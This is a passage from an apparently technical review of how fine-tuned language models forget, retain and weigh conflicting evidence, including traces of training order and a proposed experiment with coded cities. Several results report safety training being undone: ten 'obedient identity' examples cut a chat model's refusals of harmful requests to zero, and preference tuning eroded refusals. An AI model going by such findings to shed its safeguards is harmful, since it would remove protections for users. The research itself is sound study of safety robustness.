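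After training on 200 rewordings of a conflicting passage, the model could still predict the passage's keywords 10,000 steps later. Even after only 10 presentations, it forgot quickly at first, but the forgetting then levelled off and it retained some of the keywords. It forgot the mundane and scrambled passages much sooner.

The memory lasted whether the 200 rewordings came in one block at the start or at regular intervals over 5,000 steps. With one presentation every 1,200 batches, the model learned to predict the keywords perfectly, and its predictions improved in a visible step each time. The latest presentation was never more than 1,200 batches old under that schedule, so the result doesn't establish that spacing protects a memory, but it does show that the effect of a single presentation can last over a thousand steps. In the running average described earlier, with a constant rate of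 0.1, an item would have no effect left after that long. But every later item in that example was about the same quantity, whereas Sun and colleagues found almost no overlap between the weight changes from the false passages and those from the ordinary fine-tuning. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.003, compared with 0.88 between two successive blocks of the same false passage.

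None of the later instructions were relevant to any of the passages, so a coherent reasoner would have kept all of them equally well. The small overlap helps explain why the conflicting passages survived, but Sun and colleagues report no comparable figure for the mundane and scrambled ones, so the overlap doesn't explain the difference in retention. Predicting a keyword is also a weak sign of belief. After training on the Uranus passage, the model began to use "79" for unrelated quantities, including the running speed of mammals, which looks more like a stored association than a belief about their origin. The ranking of the three types is tentative because the study used only five base facts.

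### Fast suppression and slow drift

A model can stop producing an output long before it loses the knowledge needed to produce it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured the two changes separately with an artificial grammar. Each sequence starts as one symbol, and at each of four levels, rules replace every symbol with a pair of symbols, which gives 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol has six interchangeable pairs. The researchers trained a small transformer on the full grammar, then deleted half of the rules and fine-tuned the model on sequences made with the rest.

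Before fine-tuning, deleted rules accounted for about half of the branchings in the model's own sequences. This share quickly fell to nearly zero at every level, starting with the lowest. Yet replacing a kept pair in the input with a deleted one that had the same meaning barely changed the model's activations, even long after the model had stopped generating deleted pairs. The activations began to diverge only after orders of magnitude more training. Until then, given a context written with deleted rules, the model could also predict what came next almost as well as possible.

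Tripling the learning rate made suppression about three times as fast and the loss of representations about nine times as fast. Luo and colleagues tested learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003 with the optimiser Adam, which makes each step roughly as long as the learning rate η, whatever the size of the gradient. As with the order effects discussed earlier, t steps in a consistent direction cover a distance of about ηt, while t random steps cover only about η√t. The time needed to travel a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η for consistent steps and 1/η² for random ones. Suppression followed the first pattern and the loss of representations followed the second.

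This suggests that the gradient causes the suppression, while random variation between batches slowly degrades the representations. Two further tests support this. The representations decayed on the same schedule even when the researchers changed the loss to stop pushing down tokens that were already very improbable. Pulling the weights back towards their pre-trained values delayed the decay, and prevented it when the pull was strong enough, but left the suppression unchanged.

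Bayesian belief revision can explain the suppression but not the drift. A sequence has 15 branchings, and each kept rule is twice as probable under the restricted grammar, so one fine-tuning sequence multiplies the odds of that grammar by 2¹⁵, or 32,768. A Bayesian who had considered this restriction possible beforehand would stop expecting the deleted rules almost at once. But the fine-tuning sequences contain no evidence about what the deleted rules mean, so the Bayesian would still be able to read them.

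Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 34-million-parameter model trained on text that switched between English and French. During fine-tuning on English alone, the model stopped writing French long before step 100, but its French representations started to deteriorate only after about step 100. Ordinary fine-tuning often takes hundreds of steps, so this slower deterioration may not be slow by comparison, although the timing would differ in a larger model. They found a similar separation only in some cases when they fine-tuned two pre-trained coding models to use one formatting style.

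### Whether fine-tuning changes the task that the model infers

Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2023) proposed that fine-tuning changes which task a model takes a prompt to be asking for, and leaves its ability to do the other tasks largely intact. We can write the idea as

P(y | x) = Σ_t P(t | x) P(y | x, t)

where x is the prompt, y the answer and t a possible task. Fine-tuning raises P(t | x) for the tasks in the new data. The answers that the model would give to an older task, P(y | x, t), survive but rarely come out.

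They tested whether the ability was intact by changing the prompt. A prompt that looks unlike the fine-tuning data should bring back an intact ability, and O'Neill and colleagues report in their review of this work that it did. Suppose fine-tuning has raised the odds of the new task to 99 to 1. A rewording that is a thousand times as probable under the old task would shift the odds to about 10 to 1 in favour of the old task, without changing the weights. O'Neill and colleagues also describe research from 2025 in which partial explanations or even meaningless suffixes restored lost answers. A meaningless suffix contains no information about the answer, but it makes the prompt look less like the fine-tuning data.

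This account is itself Bayesian, with the task as the hidden variable. It implies that the model's beliefs about older facts may be unchanged.

Luo and colleagues ran a similar prompting test in the artificial grammar. They gave the fine-tuned network the first half of a sequence from the full grammar and had it write the second half. The network used kept rules almost exclusively. A reasoner choosing between the two grammars would have used deleted rules about half the time, because a single deleted rule in the first half is impossible under the restricted grammar and so shows that the full one is in use. However, the original training data came from one grammar that picked its rules independently, so the network had never needed to infer which source a sequence came from. Models trained on ordinary text have needed to make such inferences, because a document that begins in French or in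 legal language usually continues that way.

### Recovering answers without supplying them

The clearest evidence that lost answers can survive in the weights comes from retraining on other answers. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on statements about 100,000 invented people, then on questions about them, and then on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of that last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100 per cent to about 10 per cent, and it later rose only to about 20 per cent.

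To test whether the model had retained the old facts, Zheng and colleagues took copies from different points in training and retrained each on half of the old questions for one epoch. They then tested each copy on the other half, which it would have failed if it had lost those facts. Accuracy was nearly 100 per cent for copies from the first 150 steps and 96 per cent for a copy from the end. They call the apparent loss of knowledge "spurious forgetting" and attribute it to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply existing knowledge to a particular task.

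They found the same fragility in safety training. Training Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it a new, obedient identity cut its rate of resisting harmful requests from 100 per cent to 0. Training it on ten refusals brought the rate back to about 99 per cent.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found a case where answers returned without retraining on old material. They trained a transformer on two groups of invented people, A and B. Group A's home towns, employers and other details came from one half of the list of possible answers, and group B's came from the other half. They then trained the model on new people whose details all came from B's half. Recall of the facts about group A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly recovered as training continued on the same new facts, and then slowly declined.

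Questions about home towns all produce similar activations, so a training step on one new person also shifts the activations for everyone else. Early in training, these shifts all favour answers from B's half. Later, when the model has learned the new people individually, the shared shift makes its predictions for them worse, so training reverses it. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the scores for group A, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

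The shared shift resembles a new base rate, but a coherent reasoner would not have applied it to people it already knew about. If the three groups were equally large, the share of people with answers from A's half would fall from a half to a third, which should affect only the reasoner's guesses about strangers' home towns.

The results partly carried over to OLMo 2 1B, a pre-trained language model. When the new facts paired invented names with random answers, the model's recall of well-known facts collapsed and then recovered. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall collapsed and never recovered. Palit and colleagues suggest that the kind of product helps predict the kind of manufacturer, so the shared shift remained useful and training did not reverse it. In both cases, removing the single largest direction from each weight update restored most of the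 lost facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

O'Neill and colleagues looked for traces of lost facts in the model's probabilities. In 54 cases, a model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact, but a sentence stating that fact kept a median of 69 per cent of the log-probability it had gained in training. More than two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a fact taught later, which suggests that newer facts were interfering with recall of earlier ones. This evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not show that anyone could recover the right answers.

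Another common test is how quickly a model relearns lost material, but it needs a suitable baseline. In the bilingual experiment, the model regained its French almost immediately if retraining began by step 100. From step 1,000 onwards, it needed nearly as much retraining as a model trained only on English. That English-only model still learned French faster than an untrained network, so learning faster than an untrained network doesn't prove that any French survived. Slow relearning doesn't prove erasure either. In the artificial grammar, relearning began to take longer while the representations were still intact, because continued fine-tuning had kept lowering the probability of the deleted rules and retraining had to undo that first.

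Some forgetting is probably permanent. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing pre-training data into later training greatly reduces forgetting, but not below a minimum set by the model's limited capacity.

### A revised belief or a changed habit

If a model quickly relearns a suppressed answer, it may have updated correctly, with a new posterior that still includes the old evidence. Bayesian revision never removes old evidence from the sum of log-likelihood ratios. Suppose a reasoner sees 100 items for Paris and then 110 for London, each right 60 per cent of the time. The probability of Paris is now 1.7 per cent, but 20 more Paris items would raise it to 98.3 per cent. A reasoner who had lost the first 100 items would still be almost certain of London after seeing those 20.

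Alternatively, training may have changed only the model's output habits, such as which format or range of answers it favours, and not its beliefs. This fits the recovery experiments better. Questions about one set of invented people are not evidence about another set, so they could not have restored a posterior that had changed. Facts also returned while the model trained on data about unrelated people, and after researchers removed one direction from the weight updates, though neither gave the model evidence for those facts.

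A defender of the Bayesian reading can reply that the model revised a belief about the task. Ten examples of a new identity might persuade a reasoner that the rules had changed, and ten refusals might persuade it that they had changed back, much as a change of author could justify the quick reversal of emergent misalignment. This reply is coherent, but a defender who makes it must give up the claim that fine-tuning revised a belief about the facts. The reply also does not easily explain the collapse that Palit and colleagues observed. The format of the questions had not changed and the old facts were about different people, so there was little reason to infer a new task.

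Most of these experiments did not test the central case, because their later data did not contradict the lost answers. If a model learns that City 50337 is Paris and then trains on distances that fit London, both explanations predict that it will stop saying "Paris" and that a few Paris distances may bring the answer back. But retraining on questions about other cities, in the original format, should restore "Paris" if only a habit has changed. If the model has revised its belief, this retraining should have no effect, and the number of Paris distances needed to reverse the revision should grow with the number of London distances the model has seen.

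## Traces of training order in weights and activations

Suppose a company has moved its office and a model has learned both addresses from undated texts. The order of training would be the only clue to which address is current. To have good reason to prefer the newer one, the model would need some record of when it learned each. Several experiments have found traces of training order inside models, but none has shown a model using such a trace to choose between conflicting claims.

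### Six stages of renamed people

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *Fresh in Memory*. They took facts about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random alias such as "sjdhf", so that the model could not recognise anyone from pre-training. A typical training example paired a question about when an alias was born with the answer "1st century BC". They split the aliases into six groups of about 2,700 and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, for five epochs each. The learning rate stayed constant, so a falling rate can't explain any difference between the stages.

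After the last stage, the researchers asked the model a kind of question absent from fine-tuning, such as what an alias means, and recorded its activations. They averaged the activations for each of the six groups and projected the averages onto a plane. The averages lay close to a straight line, in the order of training. Four runs with different aliases produced roughly parallel lines. The researchers take this as a sign that the direction already existed in the pre-trained model, since four runs would be unlikely to create the same one independently.

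The stages differed on average, but individual aliases overlapped heavily. To test whether they could identify the stage of a single alias, the researchers trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of the activations. They trained each probe on 80 per cent of the aliases from two stages and tested it on the rest. Probes separated the first stage from the last with over 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Neighbouring stages were harder to tell apart, especially the early ones. When the model had trained on all six groups mixed together from the start, probes did no better than guessing, so the aliases themselves did not indicate their group.

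A probe shows only that an outside observer can extract the information. To test whether the model could also report it, the researchers trained a model in two stages and then fine-tuned it to say which stage an alias came from. The model identified the correct stage for 79.8 per cent of the aliases held out from this fine-tuning, again against a chance level of 50 per cent. The researchers don't claim that models use the information when they answer ordinary questions.

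The probing result also held for three Qwen2.5 models and for low-rank (LoRA) training of Llama-3.1-8B, where accuracy was about 85 per cent. Repeating examples was unnecessary because a single pass through five times as many examples per alias worked equally well.

### What the direction measures

"Recent" could refer to the first time the model trained on an alias or to the last. To separate the two, Krasheninnikov and colleagues retrained the finished model on one of the six groups as a seventh stage. That group's average moved to the most recent end of the line, so position on the line does not track time since first exposure. Retraining sometimes also moved the neighbouring groups in the same direction and reversed their order.

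The amount of training also matters. When one stage lasted 15 epochs instead of five, its group moved further towards the recent end. The researchers expect that a 30-epoch stage followed by a three-epoch stage would appear in the wrong order. Aliases the model had never seen lay at the opposite end from the newest ones, and a line drawn from unseen to seen aliases also put the stages in the right order. These results would fit a measure of familiarity that grows with repetition and fades with time. A model that used such a measure to find the newest claim would sometimes choose the most repeated one.

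Neither recency nor familiarity explains one result. The researchers trained the six-stage model for 30 more epochs on all the data shuffled together. By the end, it had been trained on every alias equally often and equally recently, with 30 of the 35 epochs for each alias using the shuffled data. Probes still separated the first group from the last with about 63 per cent accuracy, down from over 90 per cent. Most of the drop came in the first few epochs of shuffled training, and accuracy then stayed almost level. The researchers suggest that the distinction persists because it doesn't interfere with lowering the loss.

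They also checked whether the probes were detecting something simpler, such as larger activations or more confident answers for the newer aliases. They chose six statistics of the activations and seven of the model's output scores. For each set, they discarded examples until early and late aliases had the same mix of values, then trained new probes on the rest. At eight of the last ten token positions, these probes did about as well as probes trained on random samples of the same size. Measures taken from text the model then generated explained a few percentage points more. The researchers say the direction may still reflect some notion of confidence that these statistics miss.

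Each alias belonged to only one stage, so no stage contradicted another. This limits what we can learn from the experiment about conflicting evidence. If City 50337 appeared with Paris distances early in training and London distances later, a record attached to the alias would be of little use, because the model would need a separate record for each claim.

A smaller experiment in the same paper suggests that records of this second kind are weak. The researchers included every alias in both training stages but asked different questions about it in each. Probes correctly identified a question's stage only about 60 per cent of the time, and mixed training removed that signal. The researchers left contradictory stages to future work, and no follow-up seems to have tested them yet.

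Even a coherent reasoner could infer little from such a weak record of training order. If the company has reassigned the code, the newer claim is the right one. A record that identifies the newer claim correctly 90 per cent of the time would then justify odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the claim it marks as newer. At 60 per cent, the odds would be only 1.5 to 1.

### Order traces from shuffled pre-training

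Training on six separate groups in sequence is unusual, since developers normally shuffle their data. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found traces of order even in models trained on shuffled data. They took a large sample of a model's pre-training examples and compared the probability the model gives each example with the example's position in training. Later examples tended to be more probable. Shuffling makes an example's position independent of its content, so a reasoner who treated the examples as exchangeable would show no such tendency.

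The trace survived later fine-tuning. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of the open Pythia and OLMo models, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. In all but six, the correlation with the original model's training order was so strong that chance would produce it at most about once in 100 million times.

*Pythia* (2023) had earlier concluded that training order has little effect on memorisation. It counted only passages that a model could continue word for word, and found them spread evenly through the training data. Both findings can be true, because a slight rise in probability can be detected across many examples without making any one of them easier to reproduce. For the same reason, a model could infer very little from the trace about when it had learned a particular fact.

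### Reading the order from the weights

Training order also leaves a trace in the weights themselves. For one small gradient step on each of two datasets, A and B, we can split the results of the two orders into a shared part M and a difference D:

θ_AB = M + ½D
θ_BA = M − ½D

Swapping the training order leaves M unchanged and flips the sign of D. By the earlier derivation, D should point along the Lie bracket b = H_B g_A − H_A g_B, which a researcher can compute from the starting model before training in either order.

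Sweeney tested this prediction on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using data from six domains, including code, news and law. For each of six pairs of domains, Sweeney trained each model for one step on each domain, in both orders, and repeated this with three random seeds, which gave 72 pairs of trained models. The dot product of D and b should be positive if the first model of the pair trained on A first. The sign was right in 66 of the 72 cases (92 per cent), including all 36 for the two largest models and 14 of 18 for the smallest.

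This test requires the starting model, both data sources and both finished models. A similar test with only one finished model was right 78 per cent of the time for Qwen3-4B and no better than chance for the other three models. Without the second finished model, the shared part no longer cancels and can hide the much smaller part that depends on order.

The trace also faded quickly. In 20 further runs with Qwen3-4B, Sweeney gave both models of each pair the same additional updates on a third domain. In the 18 runs where D initially pointed the predicted way, a median of 27 per cent of the trace remained after four updates, 14 per cent after eight and 7 per cent after sixteen. By then D pointed the predicted way in 13 of the 20 runs, and coin flips would do at least that well about 13 per cent of the time. The city experiment, by comparison, took roughly 790 steps. These results are all for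 plain gradient descent. The evidence for AdamW is limited, and the simple form of the bracket barely predicts the order there.

D is small but affects what a model predicts. Sweeney used the bracket to estimate which tokens would account for the difference in loss between the two orders. For code and news, these included names such as "Facebook" and "Washington". Reducing the training weight of the ten most important tokens by 90 per cent closed a median of 32 per cent of the loss gap in Qwen3-4B. Doing the same to ten tokens of similar frequency closed 0.2 per cent.

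Order can matter much more when two changes concern related facts. *Forgetting Is Not a Fix* (2026) describes removing facts from three small models, one after another, in both orders. Relative to the size of the edits, the final weights differed between orders by 0.81 to 1.00 when the facts overlapped in meaning and by 0.47 to 0.68 when they didn't. In one model, removing facts about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre left the loss on an untargeted fact about the Colosseum at 0.85 in one order and 6.50 in the other. We would expect this pattern from the bracket, which grows when training on one dataset changes the gradient for the other.

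Computing D requires a second model trained in the opposite order, so a model has no access to D and can't use the trace as a timestamp. The trace can still change an answer, as a different starting point would, without the model representing when it learned anything.

### Equal behaviour before further training, unequal behaviour after

Training order can also leave an effect that no test of current behaviour detects. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of an early OLMo-2-1B checkpoint, taken after 49 billion tokens of pre-training, and trained each on 500 million more tokens of a single kind of text. One copy received ordinary web text, and another received safety text (harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts). All six then received identical instruction tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests.

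At this point, the web and safety copies were within about one percentage point of each other on refusal, general ability and instruction following. The researchers then trained every copy in the same way with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes preferred replies more probable than rejected ones. The preference data were meant to improve helpfulness, and refusals declined as a side effect. Averaged over three tests, the web copy's refusal rate fell by 32.2 points and the safety copy's by 24.0.

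The gap also appeared with reinforcement learning on an unrelated task, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both copies reached 59 per cent accuracy, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 points in the safety copy.

To separate order from content, Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. The table shows how many points of refusal each copy lost during DPO.

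| Test of refusal | Web text only | Safety text only | Safety text, then filtered web text | Filtered web text, then safety text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 12.7 | 2.6 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 44.2 | 25.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe requests) | 51.9 | 35.7 | 50.7 | 34.8 |

Safety text protected refusal only when it came last. Both copies in the last two columns had seen the same evidence, and a reasoner who treated it as exchangeable would resist equally in either order. These columns therefore don't fit the explanation that the main comparison first suggests, which is that two reasoners hold the same belief with different weights of evidence. The later training on arithmetic problems gave no evidence about whether to refuse a harmful request, so the loss of refusals is closer to forgetting than to revision.

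The protection depends on the extra text being a noticeable share of everything the model has seen. When the researchers started from later versions of the model, the protection fell from 9.1 points at 49 billion tokens to 3.0 at 504 billion, where it varied a lot between runs, and to about 0.5 at 4 trillion. The kind of text also matters, since a collection of writing about values and AI conduct gave no consistent protection even though it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text. The copy trained on safety text also refused more harmless requests, so the training preserved a general habit of refusing rather than good judgement about harm.

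This complicates any test of evidence weight that matches two models on their current answers and then gives them the same contrary evidence. A difference in how much their answers change may come from the path of training as well as from the evidence each model has seen.

### What would show that a model uses the record

The direction in the activations seems to be the only one of these traces that a model could use. Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider one reason a model might learn to track recency. If documents on one topic tended to arrive close together during training, knowing which material was recent would help the model predict the next batch and so lower the loss. They doubt this explanation because shuffling breaks up such clusters and the direction seems to exist already after pre-training. They also suggest that a model could use the direction to identify and resist beliefs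 implanted by recent fine-tuning, but they have no evidence that any model does.

Testing whether a model uses its internal record of training order requires changing that record, leaving everything else alone, and checking whether the model's answer changes. A preference for late evidence would not show that the model uses the record, since gradient descent produces that preference without any timestamp. Accurate probes wouldn't show it either.

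Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, ran a test of this kind on facts that had changed, such as who holds an office. Four models gave the outdated answer the higher probability in slightly more than half of 8,746 cases. The researchers selected the cases where adding a date to the question, as in "As of 2024", made the newer answer more probable than the outdated one. They measured the average change that the date produced in the activations, then added that change while the model processed the undated question. The newer answer became the more probable answer in 29 to 62 per cent of these cases, compared with 18 to 31 per cent with a random change of the same size. For one model, the figures were only 29 and 24 per cent, so without the random comparison the effect would have looked much larger than it was.

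That experiment concerned calendar time, but the method would also work for training order. Researchers could find the recency direction using codes with no conflicting evidence, then test it on other codes that the model learned as Paris early and London late. If the model relies on its record of training order, pushing the activations towards "early" should make Paris more probable, by more than a random push or a push along a direction that tracks confidence. For codes learned as London first and Paris later, the same push should favour London. If it doesn't, the push may simply favour Paris regardless of training order.

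A weakness of this version is that the activations at the code have only one position on the line, while the conflict involves two claims learned at different times. Moving the activations along the line might change how familiar the code seems without affecting which of its two meanings the model uses.

Another option is to copy activations between models. Pham and colleagues trained one model on contradictory biographies and another on only one version of each. Copying the output of the most effective attention layer from the second model into the first switched the answer to that version in 21 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the model family. Copying between two models trained in opposite orders could locate the layers where order affects the answer. This alone couldn't show that a record of time caused the effect, because the copied activations would also contain the answer.

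A model that uses its record of training order sensibly should also use it selectively. Later evidence should count for more about where an office is now, but not about where someone was born. If fine-tuning favours the later claim equally in both cases, ordinary recency is the simpler explanation. If it favours the later claim mainly for things that can change, and removing the recency direction eliminates that difference without changing other answers, the model is probably using the record. Failing to find this effect would be less informative, since a model might track time in a form that a single direction doesn't capture.

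## An experiment that separates the explanations

No published study appears to have varied both the ratio of conflicting evidence and its order for a hidden fact such as the identity of City 50337. In the closest study, *Conflicting Supervision Moves Commitment, Not Capability*, Chen (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with answers in two incompatible conventions. The runs used the same examples in ten orders, from thoroughly mixed to one convention after the other. With a cosine-decay learning rate, the second convention's share of the answers that were right under either convention was 41 to 49 per cent in nine of the orders, and 87 per cent when that convention came entirely last. The order mattered more with a constant learning rate. Among eight of the mixed orders, the gap between the highest and lowest share was 22 percentage points, compared with 4 under cosine decay.

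Chen also tried different ratios, but the conventions were only ways of writing an answer. Neither implied a further fact, such as which country a city is in, that could serve as an untrained test question. The design below applies the same kind of variation to the city task. Nobody has run this constructed example, and a pilot would probably change its numbers.

### Two cities behind one code

In this design, some training examples give distances from Paris to known cities and the rest give distances from Tokyo, all under the name City 50337. The distances include up to 200 km of noise, as in *Connecting the Dots*. London would be a poor substitute for Tokyo because it is only about 340 km from Paris, so a single noisy distance would often fit both. For the same reason, the researchers should leave out known cities about equally far from Paris and Tokyo. They should also drop the original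 dataset's few questions about distances between coded cities, which would link the codes to each other.

Every run has 6,000 examples, of which at most 1,000 concern City 50337. The rest are filler, spread evenly through the run, and give distances for other codes. Each of these codes always stands for the same city, which is never Paris or Tokyo. Runs with fewer examples about City 50337 have more filler, so the number of training steps and the learning-rate schedule stay the same. The filler also shows whether the model can learn a city at all. In the original experiment, GPT-3.5 had about 5,000 examples per code and still named the right city only 56 per cent of the time. A pilot must therefore measure how many consistent examples the chosen model needs.

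The instruction in each example comes in two versions. One says that every code stands for a single city but some entries are wrong, so the single-value reading is appropriate. The other says that a code can cover offices in two cities and each entry comes from one of them, so the mixture reading is appropriate. The distances are the same in both versions, so a model that only fits the frequencies would give the same answers to questions about the city, while a reasoner who understood the instruction would answer differently. If the answers don't differ, the model may simply have ignored the instruction, as models did with the warnings in *Negation Neglect*.

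Researchers could also ask the trained model how many cities the code stands for. *Connecting the Dots* asked a similar question in its mixture-of-functions task. The trained models chose the right number of functions more often than the untrained model did, although the training data never mentioned a mixture.

### What to vary, and what each explanation predicts

| Manipulation | Conditions |
|---|---|
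| Ratio at a fixed count | 1,000 items, with 50, 60, 70 or 90 per cent for Paris |
| Count at a fixed ratio | 100, 300 or 1,000 items, always 70 per cent for Paris |
| Order | Shuffled, all Paris items first, or all Tokyo items first |
| Repetition | 100 items shown ten times each, or 1,000 different items |
| Later training | 500 further Tokyo items, or 500 items about other codes |

Researchers should test every ratio in every order, which makes 12 conditions, because the two factors can interact. Suppose the model behaves like the running average described earlier, with a constant rate of 0.01, and the Tokyo items come last. If 70 per cent of the items are for Paris, the model ends with a Paris estimate of 5 per cent. If 90 per cent are, it ends at 37 per cent. The estimate is higher in the second case because the final Tokyo block is shorter, but a study that used only this order could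 mistake the increase for a weighing of evidence.

The next table gives the predictions of six idealised candidates. For the mixture posterior and the frequency matcher, the answer is the probability that the next record comes from Paris. For the others, it is the city the model names. "Memorised association" means training links the code to each city separately and never weighs one link against the other.

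| Candidate | Ratio | Count | Order | Repetition | Unrelated later training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-value posterior | Switches city near 50:50 | More certain with more items | No effect | Ten copies count as one item | No effect |
| Mixture posterior | Follows the share | Almost the same answer, but harder to change | No effect | Ten copies count as one item | No effect |
| Frequency matcher | Follows the share | Same answer, no harder to change | No effect | No effect | No effect |
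| Majority follower | Switches city at 50:50 | Same answer | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Last-seen rule | Varies between shuffled runs, with averages near the share | Same average | Last block decides | No effect | No effect |
| Memorised association | Each link grows with its own city's items | Both links grow | No effect unless links fade | Copies count like new items | Links may fade |

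A real network trained by gradient descent may fit none of these rows. It could match frequencies in shuffled data, favour the last block in blocked data, and lose the answer during unrelated training.

Several candidates differ in only one or two columns. With this many items, the single-value posterior can be distinguished from the majority follower only if each item is weak evidence. If the instruction states that 45 per cent of entries come from the wrong city, each item multiplies the odds by only 1.22. The single-value posterior then gives odds of 7.4 to 1 for Paris after a split of 55 to 45, and the same odds after a split of 205 to 195, because the margin is 10 items in both cases. A split of 220 to 180 has the same 55 per cent share as the first split, but its margin is 40 items, so the odds are about 3,060 to 1. The majority follower would be nearly certain of Paris in all three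 cases, and the frequency matcher would give Paris 55, 51 and 55 per cent.

To test for memorised association, researchers can instead hold the number of Paris items at 500, vary the number of Tokyo items from 0 to 500, and ask "Is City 50337 Paris?" If the model weighs the two cities against each other, adding Tokyo items should make "yes" less likely. If it has stored two independent links, the probability of "yes" should stay about the same, and the model may also answer "yes" when asked about Tokyo.

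The repetition condition tests whether the model treats copies as new evidence, but variety can matter for other reasons. In *Believe It or Not*, the researchers held the number of training steps fixed and cut the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000. Belief in one of the implanted claims fell from 80 to 50 per cent, while the more plausible claims lost little. This could mean that the model gives copies less weight than new documents, or only that it learns a claim better from varied wording. The city design can control for wording by using the same sentence template for every item, so that new items differ from copies only in the known city and the distance.

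### Testing how firmly the model holds the belief

The mixture posterior and the frequency matcher give nearly the same answers, and the main difference is how they respond to new evidence. For a Bayesian on the mixture reading whose prior is worth w items, a belief built on n items keeps a fraction

R = (w + n) / (w + n + m)

of its influence after m new ones. The new prediction is R times the old prediction plus (1 − R) times the Paris share of the new items. Li and colleagues derive this for coin flips, and it applies equally to records that come from one of two cities. With a uniform prior, w is 2. The table shows what happens when all the new items are for Tokyo.

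| Items behind the belief | Paris before | R after 10 new items | Paris after 10 | R after 100 new items | Paris after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (7 for Paris) | 0.667 | 0.545 | 0.364 | 0.107 | 0.071 |
| 1,000 (700 for Paris) | 0.700 | 0.990 | 0.693 | 0.909 | 0.636 |

Ten Tokyo items should therefore roughly halve the prediction based on 7 items against 3 and barely change the one based on 700 against 300. A running average with a constant rate of 0.05 would keep 60 per cent of either prediction after ten new items, because each update depends only on the current value and the new item. On the single-value reading, the margin between the counts determines how many Tokyo items would cancel the belief. From even starting odds, it would take 4 for 7 against 3 and 400 for 700 against 300.

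Researchers would train one model on a small set and another on a large one, check that both give Paris about the same probability, and then train both on the same Tokyo items. Ten items may be too few for a network to learn anything about a city, in which case the sets could have 100 and 1,000 items. After 100 Tokyo items, R would be 0.505 for the smaller set and 0.909 for the larger.

A second measure from Li and colleagues accounts for questions that draw muted answers. They vary the proportions in both the old and the new evidence and compare the effects on the final answer. Suppose that raising the Paris share of the old items by 10 percentage points raises the final answer by 4 points, and that raising the Paris share of 16 new items by the same amount raises it by 2. The old evidence is then worth 16 × 4/2, or 32 new items. If a question format halves every response, both effects halve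 and the result is still 32.

These measurements have so far used only evidence in prompts, where models did not behave like the ideal reasoner either. Nine models gave 64 coin flips the weight of between 20 and 53 new flips when the prompt listed them, and between 9 and 151 when it gave only the totals. Li and colleagues suggest that the models store an answer without the amount of evidence behind it, and reread the prompt each time to recover that amount. When three of the models wrote out the counts before answering, they gave the 64 flips the weight of 58 to 67 new ones.

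A fine-tuned model has no such text to reread. If it holds a belief more firmly after 1,000 items than after 100, the difference must come from the weights or the optimiser. One result from the same study suggests it might not hold the belief firmly at all. The researchers used a steering vector to write a belief directly into the activations of two models with 8 billion parameters each. Sixteen new flips removed at least three quarters of the belief, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place.

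In training, the learning rate determines how far ten items move the model, so R can't be meaningfully compared with 0.545. Researchers can only compare the two models' values of R with each other, under identical settings. Training on new items also causes forgetting, so each model needs the unrelated-data control described earlier, here with items about other codes.

Greater resistance doesn't necessarily mean that the model has kept track of more evidence, because a longer run on one code may also move the weights to where new gradients have less effect. Repetition can instead lower resistance. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), a model drilled on repeated solutions fell from 72.0 to 11.4 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition, after a further stage of training, while a comparison model without the drilling went from 78.8 to 77.5. A Bayesian who mistook copies for new evidence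 would have become harder to move. So if the model trained on repeated items changes quickly, that doesn't prove it recognised the copies. Recording how far the weights moved in each run also helps address a confound that O'Neill and colleagues left open.

### Putting a price on order sensitivity

Finding that order changes the answers rules out an exactly order-invariant posterior, but it leaves open whether the effect is large or trivial. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, measure its size with log loss, the same quantity that training minimises. They put the same examples in a prompt in many orders and compare two quantities:

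order cost = average log loss of the single orders − log loss of the averaged prediction

The averaged prediction is the mean of the probabilities from all the orders. The order cost is never negative, and it is zero only if every order gives the same probabilities to the outcomes that can occur. The paper also proves that a model's expected excess loss over a Bayesian reference equals the sum of the order cost and the averaged prediction's excess loss.

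For fine-tuning, each order requires its own training run. Suppose the evidence is evenly split, so the mixture posterior for the next record is 50 per cent Paris, and that training with Paris last gives 90 per cent while training with Tokyo last gives 10 per cent. The average of the two predictions is 50 per cent, which has a log loss of 0.69 nats, while the individual predictions have an average loss of 1.20 nats. The order cost is the difference, 0.51 nats, and it accounts for all of the excess loss over the mixture posterior. Now suppose that both orders give 90 per cent. The excess is again 0.51 nats, but the order cost is zero and the excess comes entirely from a bias towards Paris. An experiment with only one order couldn't distinguish these cases.

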